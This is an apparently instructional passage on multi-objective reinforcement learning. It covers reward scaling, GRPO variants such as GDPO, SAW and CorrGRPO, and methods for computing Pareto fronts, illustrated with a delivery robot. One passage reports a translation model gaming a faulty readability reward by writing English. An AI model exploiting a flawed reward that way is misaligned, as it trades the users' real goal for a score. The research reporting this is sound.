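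This formula removes the effect of scale. Multiplying both Qₖ and η by 20 leaves the fraction inside the exponential unchanged and multiplies the whole expression by 20. So if every Qₖ is multiplied by 20, the temperature that minimizes the expression is also multiplied by 20, which leaves Qₖ/ηₖ and the new probabilities unchanged.

For small limits, the temperature is approximately the standard deviation of Qₖ under the current policy, σₖ, divided by √(2εₖ). One update then pushes the policy in nearly the same direction as a weighted sum with

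w = (σ₁/σ₂) × √(ε₂/ε₁).

If the delivery robot treats A to D as four actions and starts with equal probabilities, equal limits imply w = 3.2, the same rate that equal standard deviations gave earlier. To halve the rate, the designer would have to cut the energy limit to a quarter of its value. MO-MPO is thus close to normalising by standard deviation and recalculating the normalisation as the policy changes.

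### Tests with rescaled rewards

Abdolmaleki and colleagues first tried MO-MPO on an agent that chooses once among three actions. Going right was best for the first objective, going left was best for the second, and going up was a compromise. When the rewards were similar in size, agents trained with MO-MPO and with a weighted sum both went up if the objectives were preferred equally, right if the first was preferred, and left if the second was preferred.

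They then multiplied the first reward by 20. MO-MPO's choices stayed the same, but with the weighted sum the agent now went right both when the two objectives were preferred equally and when the second was preferred. In the latter case, the weights were 0.1 for the first objective and 0.9 for the second, but the scaling raised the first objective's effective weight to 0.1 × 20 = 2, more than twice that of the second.

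In a harder test, Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom, which was rewarded for running fast and penalized for using energy. They trained policies with three different preferences, first with the normal energy penalty and then with one ten times as large. They scored each set of policies by its hypervolume, which is the area between the policies' outcomes and a fixed bad outcome, so a larger hypervolume means better trade-offs.

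| Energy penalty | Weighted sum | MO-MPO |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.0 million | 5.9 million |
| Ten times as large | 26 million | 69 million |

The bad outcome also moved ten times further away on the penalty axis, so a method unaffected by scale should score about ten times as high in the second row. MO-MPO's score is 11.7 times as high, but the weighted sum's is only 5.2 times as high because the weighted sum's policies no longer ran fast.

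The comparison is a little unfair to the weighted sum, which kept the same three weights in both rows. A designer who knew about the tenfold penalty could have restored the old trade-off by dividing its weight by ten, though with MO-MPO the designer doesn't need to know. Some evidence suggests that MO-MPO also learns better when scales are already reasonable. With 100 settings for each method and the normal penalty, its area was three times as large as the weighted sum's midway through training (3.3 million against 1.1 million), but only 11 per cent larger at the end. On another task, in which a humanoid copied recorded human movements, the weighted sum had the larger area. Abdolmaleki and colleagues attribute the extra area to policies that emphasised one objective far too much or too little.

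MO-MPO has to learn a separate value estimate for nearly every objective, and mapping out the trade-offs takes one training run for each setting of the limits. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggested training a single policy that takes the limits as an input, or choosing the settings more cleverly. The limits also need some tuning, because unreliable early estimates push the policy in the wrong direction if the limits are too high, and learning is slow if they are too low.

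A more basic drawback is that ε has no meaning outside the algorithm. The designer who decided that a kWh is worth 1.2 deliveries cannot enter that number directly. The formula above can convert it into a ratio of limits, but only for the current standard deviations, which change with the policy.

### Several rewards in a language model

More recent methods for language models do without a separate value estimate for each objective. Most of them modify GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, trace it back to the policy gradient, a rule that makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, the difference between the return after that action and the average return from the same situation. Earlier algorithms trained a second network to predict the average return.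 GRPO saves the memory this takes by using the average of the group instead. If answer j has a total reward of Rⱼ, its advantage is

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group.

*GDPO* points out that dividing by the standard deviation of the total reward can hide a difference that matters. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards and each group has two answers. If the totals in one group are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals in another group are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71. An answer that passes both tests therefore gets the same advantage as an answer that passes only one.

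GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation) normalises each reward within the group before adding:

| First answer | Second answer | Advantages in GRPO | Advantages in GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails both | Passes one | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Fails both | Passes both | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

The designer's weights then multiply the normalised rewards. Normalising again over the whole batch of prompts keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

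*GDPO* also claims an improvement for three answers that each have a total reward of 1, where the first two pass only the first test and the third passes only the second. With equal weights, however, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, as GRPO does. Each answer's second reward is 1 minus its first, so the two normalised rewards cancel exactly.

Separate normalisation replaces the designer's exchange rates between rewards, a drawback that the two-answer example does not show. GDPO divides each reward by a different number, whereas GRPO keeps the rates within a group by using a single divisor. In the group of four answers from the previous section, GDPO with equal weights has the same effect as raising the weight on format to 6, so a wrong answer in the right format ties with a right answer in the wrong format.

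This didn't harm correctness in tests on using software tools. NVIDIA's researchers trained two small models with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
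| 3 billion parameters | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Another experiment used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so that reward totals of 0 and 2 produced a larger update than totals of 0 and 1. The smaller model reached 29.3 per cent accuracy but never learned the format.

Other groups have found a smaller advantage. On a later version of the same benchmark, *SAW* reports that GDPO beat GRPO by 1.3 percentage points with the smaller model and lost by 0.7 points with the larger one. Hu and colleagues compared the two on programming problems with seven weighted rewards and four model sizes. The average pass rates differed by less than 0.2 points at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at the largest. Normalising each reward separately probably helps on some tasks, but these results don't support it as a general replacement for GRPO.

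### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

The most informative experiment in *GDPO* varies the designer's weights. A model with 7 billion parameters solved maths problems and earned 1 for a correct answer, plus a weighted reward for keeping its response within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. They also tried a conditional length reward, given only if the answer is correct. The table gives the percentage of responses over the limit on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Before training, the figure was 85.6 per cent.

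| Weight on length | GRPO, any short response | GDPO, any short response | GRPO, correct and short | GDPO, correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

With the ordinary length reward, halving the weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed the model's behaviour. The share of long responses clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25, and even then it stayed below 5 per cent. The paper attributes this to length being much easier to learn than correctness. In training runs with a smaller model, the length reward reached almost its full value within about 100 of 500 steps, while correctness fell at first.

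The exchange rate between correctness and length suggests another explanation, that the weights were all too far from the point where the best behaviour changes, as in the robot's jumps between policies. Before training, the model solved 55.4 per cent of the AIME problems and kept 14.4 per cent of its responses short. After GRPO with equal weights, it solved 50.2 per cent and kept 97.9 per cent short. Losing 5.2 points of correctness to gain 83.5 points on length raises the total reward for any weight on length above 5.2/83.5 = 0.06, and all four weights in the experiment were at least four times that. This threshold is a rough estimate, since the model trained on other problems and might have become more accurate if it had trained on correctness alone.

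The conditional reward changes which answers can beat which. If the weight on length is w, the rewards are:

| Answer | Ordinary length reward | Conditional length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 + w | 1 + w |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | w | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

With the ordinary reward and w = 1, a short wrong answer scores as much as a long correct one, whereas with the conditional reward a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one at any positive weight. Under the conditional reward, lowering the weight increased the share of long responses at every step in the table, though almost all of GDPO's increase came between 1 and 0.75. GDPO with a conditional reward and a weight of 1 also solved 57.7 per cent of the problems, compared with 53.1 per cent when it rewarded any short response.

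Conditional rewards suit cases where one objective is worthless without another, as brevity usually is without correctness. They have two drawbacks. When a problem is so hard that every answer in the group is wrong, the model gets no signal about length, which may be why so many responses to AIME's hard problems stayed long. Conditional rewards are also correlated by design, which explains much of the correlation that Olaleye and colleagues measured.

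### Rewards with large variance

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed adding separately normalised rewards. Its formula is GDPO's with equal weights and no normalisation over the batch, but it was designed for a different problem, which is that rewards with a large variance dominate the others. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage in GRPO are 0.20 and 0.98. After separate normalisation, both correlations are 0.71.

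The researchers compared GRPO and MO-GRPO on translation from English into Japanese and Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more, and GRPO raised it at the expense of accuracy. One model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama, learned to get high scores for readable Japanese by writing English. In the Chinese test, 68.7 per cent of that model's outputs after GRPO weren't in Chinese, compared with 14.7 per cent before training and 5.6 per cent after MO-GRPO. A language model acting as judge preferred MO-GRPO's translations to the untrained model's 71.7 per cent of the time, but preferred GRPO's only 33.2 per cent of the time.

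The readability score was faulty because it rewarded English text as readable Chinese, so Ichihara and colleagues also tried fixing it. They added a large penalty for output in the wrong language and trained again. The model trained with GRPO then produced 1.2 per cent of its outputs in another language and won 71.5 per cent of comparisons, compared with 0.6 per cent and 74.0 per cent for MO-GRPO. Most of the gap between the methods disappeared. Normalisation had limited the damage from the faulty reward, but fixing the reward improved GRPO's results more than changing the algorithm had.

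In a third test, a reward model that tends to favour long answers competed with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised Llama's score from the reward model from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. After MO-GRPO the scores were 5.28 and 0.42, almost the same as before training. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best behaviour when two important objectives conflict. Whether it is best depends on how much of one score is worth giving up for a gain in the other, which nobody had stated. When two normalised rewards mostly conflict, equal weights make them cancel, regardless of whether the gain in one would be worth the loss in the other.

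### Weights that follow the stage of learning

Separate normalisation treats a reward the model has nearly mastered like one it is still learning. *SAW* (stage-aware dynamic weighting) tries to correct this. In one of the paper's examples, a reward is close to its maximum for all four answers and varies by only 0.05 either way. Dividing by the standard deviation turns that 0.05 into 1.41, almost as much as the 1.73 that the best answer gets from a reward with real differences. This is enough to reverse the order of the top two answers.

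SAW recalculates the weights for each batch from the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean:

CVₖ = σₖ/μₖ, weightₖ = CVₖ / (CV₁ + CV₂ + … + CVₙ).

For a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, this coefficient is √((1 − p)/p). It is 0.23 for a reward that 95 per cent of answers receive, and 4.36 for one that 5 per cent receive. SAW gives these two rewards weights of 5 and 95 per cent respectively, then brings the weights closer together as the model improves on the second.

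On the tool-use benchmark, adding SAW to GRPO or GDPO raised accuracy by between 0.1 and 1.0 percentage points for models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised the combined score for quality and conciseness from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO, and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. These gains are modest, and the scores are averages of four evaluations of each model, so they don't measure variation between training runs. But SAW added less than 3 per cent to the time for each training step, while a competing method that compares the objectives' gradients added 159 to 189 per cent.

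The coefficient depends on where the reward's zero point is set, a weakness that *SAW* acknowledges. A reward with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a coefficient of 0.4, but adding 1 to every reward lowers it to 0.13. Setting weights for equal average contribution had the same flaw when the depot's lighting changed the robot's policy. Every test in *SAW* also used only two rewards.

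A more serious concern is that a reward that varies little may still matter a lot. Suppose 99 per cent of a model's answers are safe and 50 per cent are correct. SAW with GRPO would give safety a weight of 9 per cent and correctness 91 per cent. If the share of safe answers fell to 90 per cent, the weight on safety would rise to 25 per cent, but only after the model had become ten times as likely to give an unsafe answer. A designer can multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities, which raises the weight on safety at every stage but doesn't stop it from falling as safety improves.

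### Adjusting for correlated rewards

CorrGRPO, which Hu and colleagues published in September 2026, leaves the weighted sum alone and changes only what GRPO divides it by, so that a reward on a large scale no longer dominates the divisor. It replaces each covariance in the variance of the total with a correlation, which has no units:

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of R) / √(sum of all correlations between the rewards).

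The sum includes each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. Two uncorrelated rewards therefore have a divisor of √2 = 1.41, and two perfectly correlated rewards have a divisor of 2. The correlated pair's advantages are scaled down more because both rewards carry the same information. In the three-reward example from the previous section, GRPO's divisor is 3.94 and CorrGRPO's is 2.32, so switching to CorrGRPO makes all the advantages in that group 1.7 times as large.

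CorrGRPO uses the same divisor for every answer in a group, so it changes how strongly each group affects training but not the direction in which it pushes the model. Within a group, this keeps the designer's relative weights for the rewards, including any mistakes in them. A reward accidentally multiplied by 20 still counts 20 times as much.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on programming, tool use and resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. For programming, the average pass rates on four benchmarks were:

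| Model size, parameters | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

In programming, CorrGRPO was ahead at every model size. In tool use, it raised one model's share of completely correct calls from 63.4 to 67.6 per cent, but that is only about three more calls in a test set of 80. The security results varied widely. On a score that combines usefulness with resistance to attacks, the smallest model rose from 60.1 to 89.6 per cent on one benchmark, while the largest fell from 80.3 to 79.6 per cent. The consistent programming results are the best evidence for CorrGRPO, though the method is new and its developers ran these tests.

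The methods differ in what happens if someone multiplies one of the rewards by 20:

| Method | What it divides or reweights | Relative influence of that reward |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Divides the total by its standard deviation | 20 times as large |
| CorrGRPO | Divides the total by a figure based on correlations | 20 times as large |
| SAW with GRPO | Weights each reward by its coefficient of variation | 20 times as large |
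| MO-GRPO and GDPO | Divide each reward by its own standard deviation | Unchanged |
| SAW with GDPO | Applies its weights to GDPO's normalised rewards | Unchanged |

SAW with GRPO is in the upper half because scaling up a reward doesn't change its coefficient of variation. The algorithm therefore gives the reward the same weight even when it is 20 times as large.

### What normalising makes equal

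MO-GRPO gives all rewards the same standard deviation within the current group of answers. The paper claims that this makes them "contribute equally" to updating the policy, but equal standard deviations are a much weaker condition than equal importance or influence, partly because the group depends on what the policy currently does.

Suppose the robot tries out some of its policies and the algorithm normalises deliveries and energy over that sample, with equal weights. The implied exchange rate depends on which policies are in the sample:

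| Policies in the sample | Implied w, deliveries per kWh |
|---|---|
| A, B, C and D, equally often | 3.2 |
| A and B | 1.5 |
| B and D | 4.5 |
| A and F | 0.2 |

When only two policies are left, normalisation always sets the implied rate to the one at which they tie. One policy's lead on deliveries becomes the same size as the other's lead on energy, so the two cancel and the robot learns nothing from the comparison. If the designer gives deliveries slightly more weight, the policy with more deliveries wins every such comparison, however much energy it uses. The robot would then prefer F to A, using an extra 10 kWh to make 2 more deliveries. Larger, more varied samples reduce this problem, but variety tends to shrink as a policy converges.

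Normalisation also magnifies rare failures on an easy objective. Suppose 8 of 16 answers to a maths problem are correct and 15 are short. After normalisation, each correct answer gets 1 for correctness and each wrong one gets −1, while each short answer gets 0.26 for length and the long one gets −3.87. If the long answer is correct, its total is −2.87, compared with −0.74 for a short wrong answer. GDPO with equal weights therefore discourages the long correct answer more than a short wrong one, although both total 1 before normalisation. This may be one reason why GDPO left fewer responses over the limit than GRPO in the length experiment.

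MO-MPO is less prone to this because it sets one temperature for each objective across all situations. An objective can have little influence where it hardly matters and more where it matters a lot, as long as its average influence stays within the limit. But if an objective hardly varies anywhere, its temperature falls until even tiny differences bring its average influence up to the limit.

None of these rescalings makes a hard objective easier to learn. In the length experiment, both GRPO and GDPO brought almost all responses under the limit, while correctness remained the harder objective. Equal standard deviations give two rewards similar influence on the next update, but the model may learn to shorten an answer long before it learns to solve the problem.

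Continual rescaling may not be necessary. Ichihara and colleagues measured the mean and standard deviation of each translation reward once, on data from 2021, and used those values throughout training. The model avoided the one-sided behaviour seen with GRPO and did almost as well as with MO-GRPO. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising every group. This method requires a pass over the data before training, and learning can become unstable on other kinds of text, where the rewards have different spreads.

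Fixed divisors also let a designer keep a chosen exchange rate, such as 1.2 deliveries per kWh. If the divisors are the standard deviations over A to D, 4.67 for deliveries and 1.48 for energy, a weight of 1 on normalised deliveries requires a weight of 1.2 × 1.48/4.67 = 0.38 on normalised energy. If the divisors change with every batch, no fixed pair of weights can maintain this rate.

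## Computing the Pareto front before choosing

All the methods so far need someone to express a preference before or during training. An engineer can instead train a set of policies that covers the preferences people might have, measure what each policy achieves and let someone choose one. This reduces guesswork, though it takes more computing.

Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that must balance travel time against pollution. The operator pays for its pollution with credits whose price changes constantly, and working out a new plan every day would take too long. Instead, the operator can compute in advance a set of plans that includes the best one for every price, then switch plans when the price changes. The delivery company could do the same with its electricity tariff.

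### Which set to compute

The set of policies to compute depends on what the engineer can assume about the user's values. If the user would rank policies by a weighted sum and only the weights are unknown, the engineer needs a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every choice of non-negative weights. For the robot, this set is A, B and D. If the engineer assumes only that the user likes more deliveries and less energy use, any Pareto-optimal policy could be the user's favourite, so the set must cover the whole Pareto front, including C.

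Assuming less about the user takes more computation. In *Computing CCSs for Faster Multi-objective Coordination*, Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2015) compared the convex coverage set with a set that covers the Pareto front. Their example was an imaginary mining company that decides every morning which mine each village's van should drive to, where the best plan depends on the prices of gold and silver. The convex coverage set grew linearly with the number of villages, while the set covering the Pareto front grew faster. Computing either set took about 2.8 seconds with 60 villages, but with 100 villages the convex coverage set took 5.9 seconds and the set covering the front took 21.

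### Five training runs for the robot

The obvious way to find a convex coverage set is to train with many different weights and keep every policy that turns up. Optimistic linear support, the method of Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek, needs far fewer runs because it uses the policies it has already found to choose the next weights. It first trains with all the weight on one objective, then with all the weight on the other. After that it tries the weights at which two known policies tie. For the robot it goes like this:

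| Run | Weight w on energy | Best policy | New ties to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (only deliveries count) | A | – |
| 2 | Only energy counts | D | A and D at w = 3 |
| 3 | 3 | B | A and B at 1.5, B and D at 4.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | B and D tie | None |
| 5 | 1.5 | A and B tie | None |

The algorithm orders the last two runs by an optimistic estimate of how much each could improve on the policies already found. The third run showed that no policy earns more than 8 at w = 3, and the first two showed that none makes more than 20 deliveries or uses less than 1 kWh. Within those limits, a policy that makes 11 deliveries on 1 kWh could still exist. At w = 4.5 it would earn 6.5, which is 3 more than either B or D. At w = 1.5, the best policy the limits allow makes 20 deliveries on 4 kWh and earns 14, only 1.5 more than either A or B, so the algorithm checks w = 4.5 first.

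Checking the ties is enough, as Cheng proved in 1988. Between two neighbouring ties, a single known policy is the best of those found so far, so its reward plotted against w is a straight line. The best achievable reward is the highest of many such lines, so its graph can bend only upwards. The gap between the two graphs is therefore largest at one of the two ties, and if there is no gap at either tie, there is none in between.

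With two objectives, the number of runs is less than twice the number of policies in the finished set. With three, it is up to three times the number of policies, and with more objectives it can rise steeply. An engineer who can't do all the runs can stop early and still know the most reward the missing ones could add. After the third run, the robot's designer would know that the best of A, B and D is within 3 points of the highest possible reward for any w. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023), which introduces the later method GPI-LS, calls a set with this kind of bound an ε-convex coverage set, where ε is the largest possible loss.

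All this assumes that each training run finds the best policy for its weights. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mossalam, Assael and colleagues, 2016) combines optimistic linear support with neural networks, which don't guarantee this. It still uses the optimistic estimate to choose the next weights, but the estimate is no longer a true bound.

Mossalam and colleagues also avoided training every policy from scratch. Policies for similar weights tend to be similar, so they started each network from the one trained for the nearest weights. They tested this on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem where a submarine can collect a small treasure nearby or spend longer reaching a bigger one. Starting from scratch gave the largest errors. Copying the whole network reduced them but sometimes left the new policy stuck near the old one, so copying all but the last layer worked better.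 *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses the same loop of training and choosing new weights to control how a power grid is connected.

### Why weights miss policy C

Optimistic linear support never finds C, because no weighted sum selects it. On a graph of deliveries against energy, the straight line from D to B passes through 12.5 deliveries at 2 kWh, one more than C makes with the same energy. For any w, the reward at that point is the average of the rewards for B and D. C earns less than this average, and the better of B and D earns at least the average, so B or D always earns more than C.

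Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon note in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* that some papers use the terms "convex coverage set" and "Pareto coverage set" interchangeably, although their methods can find only the convex coverage set. An engineer who reads that a method finds the Pareto front should therefore check whether it trains on weighted sums. If it does, it may miss policies like C.

Weighted sums have a second weakness, because evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced policies. Suppose the engineer scales the two weights to add up to 1 and trains 11 times, raising the weight on energy from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Six runs produce A, one is a tie between A and B, two produce B and two produce D. Optimistic linear support finds the same three policies with less than half the work. If energy were measured in megajoules, the same 11 settings would produce A three times, B three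 times and D five times.

The problem also affects smooth fronts without dents. For example, a robot might be able to use any amount of energy from 1 to 25 kWh and make deliveries equal to ten times the square root of that amount. Training at w = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives policies that use 25, 6.25, 2.8, 1.6 and 1 kWh. Three of the five use less than 3 kWh, and none falls between 6.25 and 25. Das and Dennis analysed this drawback of weighted sums in 1997. A small change in the weights moves the best policy a long way where the front is nearly straight, but even a large change barely moves it where the front bends sharply.

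### Chebyshev scalarisation

Chebyshev scalarisation, a different formula, can find C. It measures how far each policy falls short of the best value of each objective, here 20 deliveries and 1 kWh, and multiplies each shortfall by a weight. The policy's score is the larger of the two weighted shortfalls, so the lowest score is best. The table uses shortfalls divided by the ranges, 12 deliveries and 4 kWh, with weights of 0.3 for deliveries and 0.7 for energy.

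| Policy | 0.3 × delivery shortfall | 0.7 × energy shortfall | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.075 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.213 | 0.175 | **0.213** |
| D | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

C wins because it does reasonably well on both objectives. A weighted sum with the same weights would add the two columns and select D, whose total of 0.3 is lower than C's 0.388.

With this formula, every policy on the robot's front is best for some weights. D is best when the weight on deliveries is below 0.2, C from 0.2 to 0.41, B from 0.41 to 0.8, and A above 0.8. Different ranges would move these boundaries but not remove any of the four policies, so the choice of scale matters less here than it does for someone who trains only once.

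The basic formula can give a policy the same score as one that dominates it. For example, a policy that makes 11.5 deliveries on 1.9 kWh dominates C but scores the same, because the delivery shortfall is still larger than the energy shortfall. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) breaks such ties in a common way, by adding a small multiple of the ordinary weighted sum.

Like other non-linear scores, Chebyshev scores don't add up over time, so Röpke and colleagues tell the agent how much of each reward it has already collected. A robot that has made plenty of deliveries today can then concentrate on saving energy.

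### Alternating between policies

The robot can do better than C without any new training. If it follows B half the time and D half the time, it averages 12.5 deliveries on 2 kWh, which is the point on the line directly above C. That is one more delivery than C makes for the same energy.

Other proportions give other points on the line, and A and B can be mixed the same way. If only averages matter and switching between policies is allowed, an engineer can build the whole front by mixing policies from a convex coverage set, and C is no longer on that front. The set is therefore useful even to people whose values don't fit a weighted sum.

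Whether averages matter depends on the situation. The charging point supplies at most 2 kWh per hour. If the robot has a battery that can carry energy over to the next hour, it can alternate between D and B and stay within the limit on average. Without such a battery, C is still its best policy.

Researchers distinguish two ways of scoring a policy when the score u is not a weighted sum:

- scalarised expected returns: u(E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …])
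- expected scalarised returns: E[u(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)]

The first formula averages the outcomes and then scores the average, while the second scores each run and then averages the scores. For example, the score could be the number of deliveries if the robot uses at most 2 kWh and zero otherwise, with each hour counted as one run. Alternating between B and D then gets 12.5 from the first formula but only 4 from the second, which averages 0 for the hours with B and 8 for the hours with D. C gets 11.5 from both.

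*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns* (Hayes, 2022) gives the example of a power station with a limit on its carbon dioxide emissions. If the limit is annual, clean days make up for dirty ones, so the station should score the average, but if it is daily, every day counts separately. Each outcome also counts separately for a patient who has only one chance to choose a treatment, since good results for other patients won't make up for a bad one.

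Deschamps and colleagues describe a delivery company with two large clients, either of which might cancel its contract if neglected. A policy that picks one client at random and serves only that client for the whole episode is fair on average, but it always leaves the other with nothing. A better policy tracks past deliveries and serves whichever client has received fewer.

Memory can therefore partly replace randomness. In an example from Röpke and colleagues, an agent earns 3 units of one objective by collecting a package or 3 units of another by delivering one, and always returns to the same situation. Without memory or randomness, it must repeat the same action forever, which gives it a total of 30 on one objective and nothing on the other with a discount factor γ of 0.9. If it remembers its last action and alternates, it gets 15.8 on one and 14.2 on the other. This matters in fields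 such as medicine, where people may prefer fixed rules to a policy that decides at random.

Average returns aren't enough to decide which policies to keep when the outcome of each run matters. A policy that uses exactly 2 kWh every hour and one that alternates between 1 and 3 kWh have the same average, but only the first stays within an hourly limit of 2 kWh. Hayes therefore compares the full distributions of outcomes. *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) also develops sets of policies based on distributions. Most of the algorithms and benchmarks below use averages, so their results apply directly only to people who care about averages.

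### Measuring a set of policies

Researchers often use hypervolume to compare methods that each produce a set of policies, as Abdolmaleki and colleagues did for their running humanoid. For two objectives, they choose a reference point that is worse than every policy on both, such as 0 deliveries on 6 kWh. Each policy covers the rectangle between itself and that point, and the hypervolume is the total area covered, counting overlaps once.

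For the robot, the area splits into strips. D is the only policy that uses less than 2 kWh, so from 1 to 2 kWh the area is 8 deliveries high. From 2 to 3 it is 11.5 high, thanks to C. From 3 to 5 it is 17 high, and from 5 to 6 it is 20:

8 × 1 + 11.5 × 1 + 17 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 73.5.

Without C, the second strip is only 8 high and the total drops to 70.

Changing the units doesn't affect how hypervolume ranks the sets. Measuring energy in watt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours makes every area 1,000 times as large, so the ranking stays the same. With equal weights, a change of units could alter the result. The choice of reference point can change the hypervolume ranking, as the next table shows.

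| Policies in the set | Area from 0 deliveries, 6 kWh | Area from 0 deliveries, 10 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 73.5 | 153.5 |
| A, B, D | 70 | 150 |
| B, C, D | 70.5 | 138.5 |
| A, C, D | 62.5 | 142.5 |

Leaving out A loses less area than leaving out B when the reference point is at 6 kWh, but more when it is at 10 kWh. A distant reference point favours policies at the ends of the front, because their rectangles grow the most. With a close one, the end policies may add no area, as happens to A and D when the reference point is at 8 deliveries and 5 kWh, the worst values among the four policies.

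Hypervolume is also a poor measure of how useful a set is to a particular person. Adding C to the other three raises it by 5 per cent. C adds nothing for a designer with a fixed exchange rate, because A, B or D is always at least as good, but it gives a designer with a strict hourly limit of 2 kWh an extra 3.5 deliveries an hour. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) warns that a varied set of mediocre policies can have a large hypervolume even though its average reward across different weights is low.

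Two other measures are based on what users would get from the set. Expected utility is the average reward when each of many possible users picks the policy in the set that is best for them. Maximum utility loss is the most that any of those users would lose by choosing from this set instead of the true front. Both measures depend on which users the researchers imagine, but at least the researchers have to state that assumption.

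### One network or many policies

Training a separate policy for every trade-off soon takes a lot of compute, so several methods share training across trade-offs. Deschamps and colleagues describe two early ones. Envelope Q-learning (2019) trains a single network that takes the weights as part of its input. Training uses many random weights, and the network can then act on weights that weren't among them. PGMORL (2020) keeps a population of policies and predicts which combination of policy and weights would improve the set most with further training. It was one of the first methods to handle tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot's joints.

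Both rely on weighted sums, so neither looks for policies like C. Pareto-conditioned networks avoid this limitation by taking the desired outcome as input instead of weights. For example, a user could request 11.5 deliveries on 2 kWh. These networks are designed for environments where the same action always has the same result, and they are not guaranteed to find the whole front.

A single network is convenient but can be unreliable. *C-MORL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that training for one set of weights can interfere with training for another, and that the range of possible weights grows quickly with the number of objectives. For a new set of weights, the network may also produce a policy that is worse on every objective than another it could have followed. Research on this approach continues, for example in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage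 Sets* (2026).

### Searching the front region by region

Röpke and colleagues' method, IPRO (iterated Pareto referent optimisation), does offer a guarantee. It divides the possible outcomes into regions and searches them one at a time.

For the robot, the algorithm would begin with A and D. Any other Pareto-optimal policy must make more than 8 deliveries on less than 5 kWh, so the third run searches that region with Chebyshev scalarisation and finds B. Two regions remain, one with more than 8 deliveries on less than 3 kWh and one with more than 17 deliveries on less than 5 kWh. The first is larger, so the algorithm searches it next and finds C. Three more searches find nothing, and the algorithm stops after seven runs with the whole front. Optimistic linear support took five runs and missed C.

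At every stage, the regions still open limit how far any missing policy can be from those already found. The engineer can therefore set a tolerance and stop once the remaining gaps are smaller. If the range of each objective is k times the tolerance, the number of searches for n objectives is at most

kⁿ − (k − 1)ⁿ.

For k = 10, this is 19 with two objectives, 271 with three and 3,439 with four. These are worst cases, but they show why exact fronts are practical only for a few objectives.

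The guarantee assumes that every search succeeds if there is something to find, which Röpke and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for a neural network. When a later result shows that an earlier search missed something, their algorithm corrects its map of the regions. They tested it with three standard learning algorithms (A2C, PPO and DQN) on three problems. The table gives the distance from each method's set to the policy it matched least closely, so lower is better.

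| Method | Deep Sea Treasure, 2 objectives | Minecart, 3 objectives | Reacher, 4 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto-conditioned networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

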